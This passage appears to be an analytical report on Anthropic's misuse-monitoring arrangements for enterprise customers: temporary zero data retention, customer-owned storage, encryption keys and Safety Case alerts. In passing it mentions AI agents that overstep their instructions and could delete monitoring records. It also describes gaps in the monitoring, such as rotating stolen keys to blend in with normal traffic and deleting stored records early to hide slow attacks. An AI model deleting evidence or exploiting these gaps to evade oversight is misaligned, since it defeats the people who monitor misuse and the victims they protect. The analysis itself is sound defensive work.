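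The deception hid the operation long enough for the group to launch its campaign, until "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims. This is good evidence that a pattern of requests over time can reveal misuse that isn't apparent from individual requests. The investigation also shows that records help identify victims, which is hard to do if nobody has kept the attackers' requests.

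The campaign is weaker evidence for a 30-day window. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, a rate that Anthropic called physically impossible for human operators. A system with a few minutes of memory could have detected that rate. In its account, Anthropic does not say what first alerted it, how long the group had been active by then or how far back the investigators had to look. Anthropic also said that it was still prototyping systems for the early detection of autonomous attacks, so the campaign is little evidence of how well the 2026 monitoring works.

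### The threat report of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The one most similar to the espionage case is GTG-10007, which was run by Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, in southern China. At least two of them were undergraduates. The group targeted roughly 50 organisations in fields such as education, energy, healthcare and finance, as well as several government agencies.

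A lead agent divided the work among many parallel subagents. The operators kept target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so each session could pick up where the last had stopped. Thirteen more agents collected public material unattended, on a schedule. A defender who examined one session at a time would therefore have had much less of the operation's history to work from than the attackers did.

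The figure of 50 is the number of targets, not successful break-ins. The operators took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic also says the operators directed their hands-on intrusions only at victims in China, which is hard to reconcile with the Southeast Asian case unless the automated part of the operation retrieved those records.

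Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring, but it does not explain how it discovered the operation or how long the operation had been running. So the case shows that attackers work across sessions, but not that Anthropic used stored records to catch them.

Two other cases in the report involve stolen keys. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, rotating among them so the traffic blended in with the owners'. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets. In every case, the thieves had taken the keys from customers' systems, not Anthropic's.

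These cases fit a 30-day window better than the espionage campaign does, since the misuse went on for weeks and each owner's past traffic would have been the obvious baseline. But they also show that attackers could continue for weeks despite whatever monitoring Anthropic had at the time. The report does not say whether Anthropic had stored the traffic on those keys. If it had, the records did not lead to quick detection, so the cases support the rule more strongly if it had not.

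It also does not directly test the 30-day rule, because all the cyber operations used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which the rule does not cover. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a rival model. That could mean that the real-time filters work, that the prospect of monitoring deters attackers, or that Anthropic missed something. The models had also been on general release for only about two months of the period.

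### What the rule adds for customers with ZDR

The 30-day rule affected only organisations with ZDR, so most attackers would leave records with Anthropic even without the rule. For example, a spy who opens a new account directly with Anthropic would normally be on standard retention.

In the accounts the rule affected, the most likely dangers are a stolen key, a dishonest employee and an agent that oversteps. Anthropic's list of threats includes stolen keys and agents that overstep, and banks already monitor their staff for dishonesty. The two espionage cases are the most striking evidence for watching traffic over time, but it is not clear that they involved accounts like these. The stolen-key cases are more relevant, though Anthropic has not said whether any of those keys belonged to a customer with ZDR.

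## Temporary zero data retention and the stages of the rollout

Since 1 September 2026, Anthropic has let some business customers use Fable models without the 30-day data retention that cross-request monitoring depends on. It offers them this temporary ZDR until they move to EFS. Anthropic has published only a short description of the terms and gives no end date, but AWS has told its own customers that the arrangement runs through 31 December 2026.

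### Who can get it

Temporary ZDR covers Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and is available only to customers eligible for EFS. Anthropic says EFS is for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult to let Anthropic hold their data, but it does not publish a test for eligibility. A bank or hospital therefore cannot tell from the documentation whether it qualifies.

Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider contacts eligible organisations directly. According to Anthropic, the notices go to some of the organisations that already use Claude with ZDR, so an existing ZDR agreement seems to help. A customer that hasn't been contacted can ask to be considered by filling in the EFS sign-up form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. Anthropic warns on the form that completing it does not guarantee access.

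Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock request ZDR from their AWS account team. AWS's *Data retention* explains that AWS and the model's developer decide together whether to grant it, separately for each account and model. A bank with ZDR for Fable 5.1 in one AWS account therefore can't assume it also has ZDR for Fable 5.2 or in another department's account.

### What counts as internal use

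Customers may use temporary ZDR only for their "own internal business applications". That clearly covers a bank analyst summarising loan files, but almost certainly not a chatbot that the bank offers to its account holders.

Law firms and consultancies are harder to classify. When a lawyer uses Fable to review a client's contract, only the firm's staff use the model, but the work is for someone else. Anthropic does not say in its list of Covered Models how it would treat such work. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, however, which sets the rules for giving vetted security professionals looser cyber filters, counts security work for a client as external use. That work needs separate approval, even if the client sees only a finished report.

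If Anthropic applied the same definition to temporary ZDR, the permission would not cover most of a law firm's privileged work. That would make little sense, since Anthropic consulted law firms about EFS and gave privileged material as an example of what customers needed to protect. Anthropic probably intends a looser definition here, but a law firm would be wise to get written confirmation.

### Firms that sell products built on Claude

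The limit to internal use matters most to software companies that build Claude into their products. Under the basic terms, a company such as Box could let its own staff use Fable with ZDR but could not offer that to its customers.

Anthropic allows exceptions for "certain products built on Claude". The companies that make these products can extend ZDR to their own customers under terms agreed with Anthropic, but only to business customers who are themselves eligible. Anthropic doesn't name the products or publish the terms, though it says it is working to support more products.

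Whether Anthropic stores a document can depend on which software sends it. Suppose a bank has temporary ZDR and also buys a research tool that runs on Fable. If an analyst sends a loan file to Fable through the bank's own software, Anthropic normally keeps no stored copy. If the analyst uploads the same file to the research tool, the 30-day rule applies unless the tool's maker has its own agreement with Anthropic and the bank qualifies under it. The bank's permission does not cover data it sends to a supplier, so the bank still has to ask each supplier which models it uses and on what terms.

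Anthropic's caution is understandable, because it can vet a software company much more easily than it can vet everyone who uses that company's product. It is stricter still in its cyber programme, where it does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely and requires data retention for the more limited products it does accept.

Several companies that build on Claude, including Snowflake, Rogo and Cognition, publicly welcomed EFS in September. Anthropic said then that it was also working to support third-party products under EFS, so some of these companies' customers may get it later than firms that use Claude directly.

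### What still applies

Customers with temporary ZDR still have to follow the Usage Policy, Anthropic's rules on what people may do with Claude. The real-time classifiers still check every request, and Anthropic's enforcement systems still cover all traffic.

The two-year exception for flagged sessions applies here, as it does under all of Anthropic's ZDR arrangements. Anthropic keeps classifier results under ordinary ZDR but has not said whether it does so for Fable.

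Anthropic may change or withdraw temporary ZDR, including in response to misuse, and its published terms include no notice period. A bank that builds an important process on Fable under these terms therefore needs a fallback. An Opus model is the obvious choice, because the bank can keep using it under ordinary ZDR.

### From announcement to public beta

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic announces EFS and offers temporary ZDR for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 |
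| November | Anthropic makes Fable 5.2 a Covered Model on 9 November and extends temporary ZDR to it |
| About 23 November | EFS enters public beta |
| 31 December | Temporary ZDR ends for AWS customers, according to AWS |

In September, Anthropic promised to roll out EFS in phases starting in the autumn, and aimed to make it broadly available that season. The first phase started on time. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic Softens Its Data Retention Policy For Mythos And Fable Model Use*, reported the change on 23 November, and the next day Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, described it as a public beta.

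EFS was not yet broadly available in early December. Only eligible organisations can join the public beta, and Pogorelec reported that support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. On 2 December, Anthropic still described general availability as a future event in the rules of its cyber programme.

It is also unclear whether the beta should have ended temporary ZDR. In its announcement of EFS, Anthropic offered ZDR until EFS was "ready", but in the launch post for Fable 5.1, which Willing quotes, it wrote "available". A beta could arguably meet either condition. In practice, the beta does not seem to have ended the exemptions, because in December Anthropic's cyber rules still provided for customers who had them.

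### The deadline for AWS customers

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers who are eligible for EFS get ZDR through 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days so that automated systems can check it for abuse. AWS staff may also review traffic that a classifier flags. In its launch post for Fable 5.1, AWS gave the same end date for Claude Platform on AWS, the service that Anthropic runs for Amazon's customers.

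There was no public sign by early December that AWS had moved the date. The date may not apply to Fable 5.2, because AWS set it before that model came out and named only Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. By late November, AWS had added Fable 5.2 to its general guidance on retention, which offers ZDR to EFS-eligible customers but mentions no deadline. Anthropic has published no deadline for its direct customers.

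If the date doesn't change, AWS customers have 38 days between the first reports of the beta and the end of temporary ZDR. In that time, a bank has to set up storage and encryption keys, decide who will investigate alerts, and get the new arrangement through its own compliance review. Many banks restrict changes to their computer systems around the end of the year, so they may have less time.

What happens to a Bedrock customer that misses the deadline probably depends on its retention mode, the setting that controls whether AWS may keep prompts and outputs and who may review them. If the mode forbids retention, AWS blocks requests to any model that requires it. The bank's requests to Fable would then start to fail on 1 January, which would be disruptive but not expose any data.

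A bank whose mode permits retention and human review might not notice when its ZDR ends. It may have chosen that mode in the summer, when Fable 5 on Bedrock required it. While the bank has ZDR for a model, AWS stores nothing from that model, even in this mode. When ZDR ends, the bank's requests would still work without an error message, but AWS would start to store them. This is an inference from AWS's description of the modes, since AWS has not explained how it will handle the changeover. A bank could protect itself by switching to the mode that forbids retention before the year ends, so that its requests fail if its ZDR has lapsed.

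Customers who buy directly from Anthropic would face a similar choice if it withdrew temporary ZDR. They could move to EFS, go back to another Claude model, or accept the 30-day rule by switching on retention for a workspace. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, that change normally takes effect at once and applies only to later requests, so it would not create a record of work already done under temporary ZDR. A customer cannot switch retention off again if the workspace uses customer-managed encryption keys.

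### The gap in monitoring

In its announcement of 1 September, Anthropic said that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding the data is "not sufficient" to detect the most sophisticated misuse. That is largely what happens under ZDR, yet Anthropic also offers eligible customers ZDR on Fable until EFS is ready. Until these customers move to EFS, their traffic will not undergo the cross-request monitoring that Anthropic calls necessary.

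An AWS customer that used the offer from its first day to its last would go four months without this monitoring. That is nearly twice as long as the 30-day rule had been in force before September, counting only the roughly nine weeks when Fable was available.

Anthropic does not answer this objection in its announcement or its policy pages. It calls the arrangement a transition and points out that the other safeguards still apply, but it doesn't explain why it can do without cross-request monitoring for these customers. It also doesn't estimate the added risk or say how many customers have the exemption. If most of the ZDR customers affected by the June rule have it, the rule has done little since September, but if only a few dozen firms do, the gap in monitoring is small.

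Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw temporary ZDR in response to misuse. Without stored traffic, however, it would learn of misuse only if a single request looked bad enough to flag, or if the customer or a victim reported it.

The decision has a reasonable defence. The customers are companies Anthropic knows, and they may use the exemption only for internal work. Many of them already used weaker Claude models under ZDR. They can also keep and search their own logs, since ZDR restricts only what the provider stores. If Anthropic keeps classifier results for Fable, it could still count each account's flags. But it hasn't said that it does this, and Pogorelec describes the older ZDR safeguards as screening individual requests.

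This defence works best when the attacker is the customer itself, which was never the main worry with large banks. It is weaker against a thief who has stolen the bank's API key or an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, because vetting the bank prevents neither.

The gap is widest in the cyber programme. Anthropic requires data retention from participants so that it can monitor misuse, but it exempts organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos. These organisations can use every model in the programme with ZDR for internal work, including Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, although Anthropic's list of Covered Models offers temporary ZDR only for Fable. An approved security team can therefore use Mythos with loosened cyber filters and normally leave no record for cross-request monitoring. On Amazon Bedrock, only organisations with an exemption can join for now,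 because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of safety flags that the programme otherwise requires.

Anthropic offsets some of this risk with stricter entry conditions. It verifies applicants' identities, and members must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will stop accepting long-lived keys even in the programme's lowest tier. These rules would limit how long a thief could use a stolen key. The published terms of temporary ZDR for Fable contain no such requirements, although individual agreements may.

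## Records and encryption keys in the customer's cloud

EFS is meant to close this monitoring gap by again storing the text of each request, but in the customer's own cloud account. The customer can also control the encryption key. Anthropic's software can still read the records, because the monitoring requires it.

### One request, from prompt to stored record

Suppose the bank's analyst sends a loan file to Fable 5.2 from a workspace that uses EFS. Until the model returns its summary, EFS works the same way as ZDR. If the bank uses prompt caching, which avoids processing the same long document twice, the servers also hold a processed form of the file in memory until the cache expires.

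The provider then sends a record of the exchange to the bank's storage, usually a "bucket" (a file container with its own access rules). Anthropic calls the record "Sealed Safety Data" and explains that "not stored" under EFS means not stored by Anthropic. Pogorelec, citing Anthropic's description of the beta, says neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

The provider must therefore hold the record for some time before the transfer. Neither Anthropic's retention guide nor Pogorelec's article gives a maximum time or specifies whether the record waits in memory or on disk. A few seconds in memory would add almost nothing to the exposure that already exists during inference. A queue on disk that empties every few hours would be short-term retention, and an intruder could read the records in it, or a court could order the provider to hand them over. A bank with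 strict rules should get the provider to state the maximum time in writing, including for transfers that fail.

The monitoring later reads the record back. Anthropic says its automated systems analyse "a rolling window of traffic", and that customers pay their cloud provider for reads and egress (data leaving the storage service). These charges suggest that software outside the bank's account fetches the records. The loan file may therefore leave the bank's control twice, once to get the model's answer and again for monitoring. If the monitoring finds signs of serious misuse, it creates a Safety Case for the bank's staff to investigate.

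In Anthropic's announcement, Wells Fargo correctly says that it keeps custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection. Cognition, which makes AI software engineers, says that customer data and identities "never leave our side". That can't be literally true, because Cognition's service sends prompts to Claude.

The bank has to leave its records in place for the length of the rolling window. Help Net Security pointed out in September that Anthropic had not said how long the window is. Thirty days is a reasonable guess, since that is the retention period for Covered Models.

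The two-year exception for flagged traffic may also apply under EFS. Anthropic's retention guide lists EFS as one of its data arrangements and says the company may keep flagged inputs and outputs "regardless of arrangement". This is hard to reconcile with the promise that no copy remains after the transfer. Anthropic might copy flagged text before the transfer, or it might have written the exception for older arrangements and not yet revised it. A bank has reason to settle this in its contract, because flagged text may be the text it least wants someone else to hold.

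### Three controls, partly linked

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed encryption keys (CMEKs) and fully automated review are each optional. Customers therefore can't tell where a supplier's records are just from its statement that it "uses EFS". They should ask which controls the supplier has turned on, and for which workspaces.

Developers can manage the controls through the API. Anthropic's technical reference *Workspaces* lists separate settings for the storage of monitoring records, the storage of transcript copies, and human review by Anthropic. Each storage setting can be "internal", which leaves the data with the provider, or "external", which sends it to the customer's storage.

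The API rejects any request to use external storage for monitoring records while human review is on, because Anthropic does not offer human review of data in a customer's own storage. A bank can turn human review off and still leave its monitoring records with Anthropic. If it does this and manages its account through AWS or Google Cloud, it must use external storage for transcript copies, because that is the only place where it receives flagged requests to review.

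Anthropic's September announcement named storage services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Pogorelec's list for the November beta included only Amazon S3 and Google Cloud Storage. AWS has said that EFS "plans to enable" customer-owned buckets and customer-managed keys on Bedrock, although Pogorelec reported that EFS was already available there. A Bedrock customer should check that both controls work in its account before relying on them.

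Anthropic says that none of the three controls changes the model's behaviour, API prices or rate limits. They do affect which features a customer can use:

| Feature | Effect of EFS on Anthropic's own API |
|---|---|
| Batch processing | Anthropic refuses new batches |
| Managed Agents run by Anthropic | No sessions run |
| Answers in a fixed format | Unavailable on Covered Models if the customer uses its own key |
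| Message threads | Anthropic blocks some requests, so the customer must send the full conversation each time |
| Files API and code execution | Available, but their stored data falls outside EFS |

The last row is the easiest to miss, just as it is under ordinary ZDR, because newer versions of Claude's web search and web fetch tools run code by default to filter results. A developer who upgrades a search tool could start leaving data with Anthropic without meaning to. Turning off the filtering avoids this.

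### How a customer-managed key works

The bank creates a CMEK in its cloud provider's key management service, such as AWS KMS. Anthropic's systems encrypt the stored data with data keys, and encrypt, or "wrap", those data keys with the CMEK. To read a record, the systems send the key management service a request to unwrap the data key. The bank can therefore make a large archive unreadable by refusing these requests, without finding or deleting any files.

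Following Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS*, the bank's administrator writes a policy that gives Anthropic limited use of the key. One named Anthropic identity can encrypt and decrypt with it, but only for requests that carry the bank's organisation ID. The identity can also read the key's description, but it cannot change the policy or delete the key. The bank can restrict the key further to particular workspaces.

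The administrator must copy Anthropic's identity from the published instructions, never from an email or chat message, because an impostor with access to the key might be able to decrypt the bank's data. Someone with administrator rights in Claude then adds the key, checks the connection and attaches the key to a workspace. Each check leaves four access-denied errors in AWS's log, which Anthropic tells customers to expect. The errors presumably come from testing whether the key's permissions block the requests they should.

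According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, the bank can't remove or replace a key once it has attached one. The key protects only data written after it takes effect, so older records stay under Anthropic's key. A workspace with a customer-managed key can't turn retention off, so Anthropic still holds the records of a customer that uses such a key without customer-owned storage.

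The customer's key does not cover all data. The June version of Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* excluded caches, activity logs and any data with a lifetime shorter than 24 hours. If those exclusions also apply to EFS, the bank's key might not cover the copy awaiting transfer.

In rare cases, such as an investigation of severely harmful content, Anthropic can also encrypt a copy of the content with a different key, so that the investigation can continue even if the customer withdraws its own. Either a human reviewer or an automated system can trigger this. Anthropic promises to notify the customer each time in *Access Transparency*, which describes a log of staff access to customer data. Anthropic documents this practice for CMEKs in general. If it also happens under EFS with customer-owned storage, it is another exception to the promise that the provider keeps no copy.

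### What the logs show

Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* promises that every operation Anthropic performs with the key will appear in the customer's cloud audit log. However, Anthropic's systems cache keys for short periods, so they can decrypt several records after a single call to the bank's key. The log can therefore show that Anthropic used the key on Tuesday morning, but not how many loan files anyone opened.

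The Access Transparency log is better for that purpose. It records each time an Anthropic employee views covered content, with the employee's department and the reason, but not their name. Entries can take up to two business days to appear, so the log is not useful for real-time alerts. Under EFS, attaching the first key turns the log on if it is off.

The Access Transparency log does not record automated processing, and almost all of the reading under EFS is automated. To track that reading, the bank needs the access logs of its own storage bucket, which can record which outside identity fetched which file and when. This is one advantage of customer-owned storage over a CMEK alone. The bank may have to turn on detailed logging itself and pay for it.

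### What happens when the customer withdraws the key

The bank can disable or delete its key. AWS's *Enable and disable keys* describes disabling as temporary and easily undone, and recommends it over deletion. AWS stops the key from working almost immediately, but Anthropic caches keys, so its systems may be able to decrypt data for about another hour. Disabling the key is therefore a slow way to stop an intruder who is already reading records.

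In June, Anthropic warned that revoking or disabling a key would make the protected data permanently inaccessible. Its current overview mentions unrecoverable data only when the customer deletes the key. The newer wording matches AWS's description better, since the encrypted data should become readable again when the customer re-enables the key. A bank should still test disabling and re-enabling a key in a spare workspace before including it in an emergency plan.

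AWS warns that nobody can decrypt the data once the customer deletes the encryption key, and Anthropic says it can't recover the data either. This can be useful to a bank that wants to be certain an archive is destroyed, but disastrous if an administrator deletes the key by mistake.

The general rules for CMEKs cover data that Anthropic stores, and they may not apply to a bank's own bucket. Under EFS, the bank may also have a key on that bucket, set up through the cloud provider. Disabling that key should stop the monitoring from reading the records, but the one-hour delay may not apply, because it comes from Anthropic's caching.

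### Which risks each control removes

A CMEK and customer-owned storage protect against different things:

| Risk | Customer's key, records at Anthropic | Records in the customer's storage |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff read records | Still possible, but logged | Anthropic offers no human review of these records |
| Thief copies the provider's stored files | Files are unreadable without the key | The provider normally has no files to copy after transfer |
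| Intruder takes over the provider's live systems | Can read whatever those systems can decrypt | Can read live traffic, and perhaps the bucket |
| Court orders the provider to hand over records | Provider has them and can decrypt them while the key works | Provider normally has no copy, but may still have access |
| Thief or court targets the customer | Little change | The customer now has a larger archive to protect or disclose |

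Neither control makes it mathematically impossible for Anthropic's staff to read a record, because the monitoring software can read the bucket and people at Anthropic write and run that software. The bank relies on Anthropic's internal controls to keep people out, although the bank's own logs could reveal unusual access. This arrangement is still a big improvement over the human review that the 30-day rule allows.

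Customer-owned storage helps most against theft of stored data. A thief who copied Anthropic's archive would get none of the bank's EFS records except any awaiting transfer or kept by Anthropic under an exception. But the monitoring service becomes a more attractive target because it has permission to read many companies' buckets. Customers can reduce this risk by giving the service access only to the EFS bucket and setting alerts for unusual read volumes.

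The legal position is less certain. An order like the one in the New York Times case can't preserve text that the provider no longer has. But the CLOUD Act covers data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", and a lawyer could argue that permission to read a bucket amounts to control. An opposing lawyer could reply that the bank can revoke that permission and that Anthropic has it only for monitoring. A demand for the data could also go to Amazon or Google, which host the storage, or to the bank.

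EFS can also increase the bank's own exposure in lawsuits, which gets less attention. A bank that used ZDR and kept no logs of its own had few records an opponent could request. With EFS, it has at least a rolling archive of its staff's prompts and Claude's answers, and a court may order it to stop deleting them. Many banks already have to keep communications records, so this may be a small change for them, but it could be a larger one for a law firm.

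### What the storage costs

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays for storage, writes, reads and egress. Suppose a bank makes 2 million requests a month, each producing a 120-kilobyte record, for a total of 240 gigabytes. The bank keeps each record in its own file for a month, and software outside Amazon's network reads each record once. The table uses Amazon's 2025 US list prices for standard S3 storage, without discounts or free allowances.

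| Charge | Calculation | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 240 GB × $0.023 | $5.52 |
| Writes | 2 million × $0.005 per 1,000 | $10.00 |
| Reads | 2 million × $0.0004 per 1,000 | $0.80 |
| Egress | 240 GB × $0.09 | $21.60 |
| Total | | $37.92 |

A customer-managed key in AWS would add about $13 if every write and read needed its own call to the key. Caching would reduce that. If the monitoring ran in the same AWS region as the bucket, there would normally be no egress charge, and the total without the key would fall to about $16.

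The monthly cost depends most on how many times the monitoring reads each record. If it fetched the whole 30-day window again every day, it would make 60 million reads and move 7,200 gigabytes a month. Reads would cost $24 and egress $648, which would bring the total monthly cost to about $688. A well-designed system would probably read each record once and keep a compact summary, but a bank should check how often records are read before it chooses a region for its bucket.

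Records from AI agents could be much larger than 120 kilobytes, because an agent often sends its whole history to the model with each new step. At 4 megabytes per record, the same 2 million requests would take up 8,000 gigabytes. Storage would cost $184, and reading everything once would cost $720 in egress fees.

Even these sums are small compared with the price of using the model. At roughly four characters per token (the word fragments by which providers charge), 240 gigabytes of text is about 60 billion tokens, which would cost the bank $60,000 at an invented price of $1 per million tokens. Losing batch processing could cost more than storage, because Anthropic has long sold batches at half price. A bank that moved all this work from batches to ordinary requests would pay an extra $30,000 a month at the invented price.

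### When storage or a key fails

A bucket is unlikely to fill up, because services like S3 have no fixed limit on the total size of a bucket. More likely, an administrator changes an access rule, deletes the bucket or lets the cloud account lapse, and the provider can no longer write to it. The provider could respond in three ways:

- It could hold the record until the bucket works again. Monitoring would continue, but the provider would be storing the bank's text for longer.
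- It could discard the record. That protects the bank's privacy but leaves a gap in the monitoring, which an attacker with access to the bank's cloud account could create on purpose.
- It could refuse further requests to Fable. That preserves both privacy and monitoring, but the bank's software stops working.

Anthropic's announcement and retention guide don't specify which of these happens. Anthropic already rejects Covered Model requests from workspaces without retention, so refusal would be consistent with that practice. But a transfer can fail after the model has answered, so Anthropic would still have to decide what to do with at least one record.

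A bucket's access rules can also be wrong without causing an obvious error. If they let the provider write records but not read them, the archive would grow normally, but the monitoring would have nothing to analyse. If they are too loose, outsiders may be able to read the loan files, and Anthropic can't prevent that. The documented errors cover a narrower set of mistakes, such as combining external storage with human review.

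AWS says that a disabled key can't perform any cryptographic operation, so a bucket that depends on it should be unable to encrypt new records or decrypt old ones. The monitoring would then have no records to read. Before planning to use the key as an emergency switch, a bank should ask whether Anthropic would also cut off its access to Fable.

Early deletion is the hardest failure to prevent, because customers wanted EFS in order to control the records. A bank might delete records after a week to save money or follow its own privacy rules, which would hide slow attacks from the monitoring. An employee who misuses Claude could delete the evidence, as could a thief who has the right cloud password or an AI agent that comes across it.

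Amazon and Google offer settings that stop anyone from deleting a file before a fixed date. A bank can apply one to the EFS bucket and keep the bucket in a separate cloud account that its developers and agents can't reach. The lock would have to match the length of the monitoring window, and the bank couldn't delete a client's file early even if the client asked.

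## Automated review, alerts and enforcement

As long as the bank leaves its records in place, automated systems scan them for signs of serious misuse. The analysis covers a fixed-length rolling window of recent traffic, so the oldest records drop out as new ones come in.

Anthropic says the systems look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. It introduces this list with "including", so the list may be incomplete. In the same announcement, Anthropic mentions fraud as a typical abuse of AI models but doesn't say whether EFS looks for it. A bank that has to tell its employees how it monitors them will need a fuller list.

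Offensive cyber work shows up mostly in the text of the requests, while a stolen key may show up only in their timing, their number and the network they come from. Anthropic calls the material in the customer's storage "activity data" but doesn't say whether this includes network addresses. If it doesn't, the monitoring must get the addresses from somewhere else, such as the provider's connection logs, and the provider would then be keeping some record of the bank's traffic.

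### What a Safety Case contains

A Safety Case, the alert that EFS creates for the customer's staff, contains no prompts or responses, according to Pogorelec. Security teams can collect it from their cloud storage or through an API, then feed it into their security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs from across a company and alerts staff to suspicious events. A bank would typically write a small program that checks for new Safety Cases every few minutes and converts them to the SIEM's format. A rule in the SIEM then determines whom to call. Neither Pogorelec nor Anthropic's announcement gives a time limit for EFS to create a Safety Case after misuse occurs.

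Leaving the flagged text out of a Safety Case is sensible, because many people can read a company's SIEM, sometimes including contractors who watch it overnight. If a bank's Safety Case quoted a prompt about an unannounced takeover, it would reveal the deal to people the bank had kept from knowing about it. Even without quotations, an alert about possible biological weapons work in a drug company's workspace reveals something about the project. The published descriptions also don't rule out that a Safety Case includes a written summary of the flagged requests. A bank should look at a few real Safety Cases before it opens them to its whole security team.

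Neither source lists the fields in a Safety Case. To be useful, a Safety Case would have to give the suspected misuse, the time, and the workspace or key involved, and identify the relevant records. Anthropic's log of staff access to customer data is similar. According to Anthropic's documentation, each entry gives the workspace and the ID of the message that an Anthropic employee viewed. The API returned the same ID with the original answer, so a customer that saved its IDs can trace the entry to an application and a user. A bank would be wise to save these IDs in case Safety Cases use them too.

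Many companies already send other Claude events to their SIEM. Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* describes the Compliance API, which reports logins, administrators' actions and configuration changes, and has ready-made connections to products from more than 100 providers. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, says its connection imports sign-ins, role changes and the full life cycle of each API key. An analyst who has just received a Safety Case can use these events as background, for example to check when someone created a key, but they don't include what a thief asked Claude with it.

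### Who reads flagged conversations

The biggest change from the 30-day rule is in who investigates:

| | 30-day rule, records held by Anthropic | EFS, records in the customer's storage |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's own staff |
| What triggers a review | An automated flag for potential harm, for example | A Safety Case, or any other reason the customer chooses |
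| What they can read | The stored conversation | Whatever the customer's access rules allow |
| Who logs the access | Anthropic, which can share the log with eligible customers | The customer |

Anthropic's log records one of two reasons for each view of a conversation. "Safety review" means an employee was investigating a possible breach of the rules, and "incident response" means the employee was looking into an incident affecting the customer. The customer learns of the access afterwards and cannot object beforehand. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a bank can decide in advance that only two named people may open its merger team's records.

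An administrator opts in to fully automated review through the API by turning off Anthropic's human review for a workspace. Anthropic warns that the API may leave the review setting unchanged if another request changes the workspace at the same moment. An administrator should check the setting afterwards.

Anthropic's announcement says only that EFS doesn't require human review by its employees, but Pogorelec says that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations. Pogorelec's stronger claim fits customers who use their own storage, because the API doesn't allow human review with that storage. Customers who leave their monitoring records with Anthropic get the same protection only if they turn human review off.

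Anthropic notes that a customer that turns off human review loses batch processing and hosted Managed Agents, even if it uses no other part of EFS. The customer also loses Anthropic's experienced reviewers. A hospital's security team may never have investigated a biology alert, and might struggle to tell vaccine research from something dangerous. Anthropic says human review of flags helps confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. A small firm could reasonably prefer to have Anthropic's specialists do this, but it would then have to leave its monitoring records with Anthropic.

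### A leaked key, from flag to decision

Suppose the bank's loan software uses a single API key to send about 3,000 requests each working day, between 8am and 6pm, always from the bank's own data centre. On Tuesday, a developer accidentally publishes the key with some sample code. At 2.10 the next morning, a thief starts using it through a hosting company that the bank has never dealt with. By 5am the thief has sent 400 requests, most about the login systems of a regional electricity company. Fable's filters pass the requests for exploits to an Opus model, but Fable answers many of the others because they look like ordinary software maintenance.

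The monitoring links the odd hour, the unfamiliar network and the change of subject, and opens a Safety Case at 5.40am. The bank's SIEM receives the case and calls the analyst on duty.

The analyst first finds out what the key is for. Anthropic's *Organization*, the reference for its account-management API, lists a call that returns information about a key without revealing the secret. A usage report broken down by time shows traffic at an hour when the loan software is normally idle. Neither result proves theft, because a developer could have been working late. The decisive evidence is the bank's own server logs, which show that the loan software sent nothing overnight, so someone else must have sent the 400 requests.

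The analyst disables the key at once. This stops the loan software until a developer installs a new key, but nobody is using the software at 6am. (If the thief had stolen an employee's login instead, an administrator could have signed that employee out of Claude everywhere with one call to the same API.) A colleague with the right clearance then opens the stored records and finds that the thief was targeting the electricity company. The bank now has to decide whether to warn the company.

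A false alarm could start in almost the same way. Three months later, another Safety Case reports heavy night-time use of the key from an unfamiliar network. This time, the server logs account for every request. The bank had moved the loan software to a backup data centre overnight to rehearse for an outage, and the software was working through a backlog. The analyst confirms this with the team in charge and closes the case in ten minutes without reading any prompts. The customer's own staff can handle this kind of alert faster and less intrusively than a reviewer at Anthropic, who could not have checked the bank's calendar and would probably have had to open some loan files to see that they were harmless.

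The next rehearsal may set off the same alert. Pogorelec reports that nobody uses the stored information to train models or classifiers, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe a way for customers to mark an alert as false. The bank could mute such alerts in its SIEM during planned work, but it would then miss a thief who struck the same night.

### What Anthropic learns, and what it can do

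After the real theft, the bank knows that someone used Claude to look for weaknesses at an electricity company, but Anthropic may know very little. Where Anthropic runs the monitoring, its software creates the Safety Case, so its systems must register the suspicious activity at that moment. Anthropic could keep a copy of the Safety Case without keeping any prompts or responses, since it contains neither. Its announcement doesn't say whether it does, or whether its staff can see how many alerts a customer has had. Keeping classifier results, as Anthropic does under ordinary ZDR, would at least let it notice a customer with a growing number of alerts.

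The announcement says that flags go directly to the customer and "their people take it from there". It quotes a customer praising control over "what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected". The announcement doesn't require the bank to tell Anthropic what it found, warn the electricity company, or even open the Safety Case, though individual contracts may. US anti-money-laundering law is stricter and requires banks to report suspicious transactions to the government.

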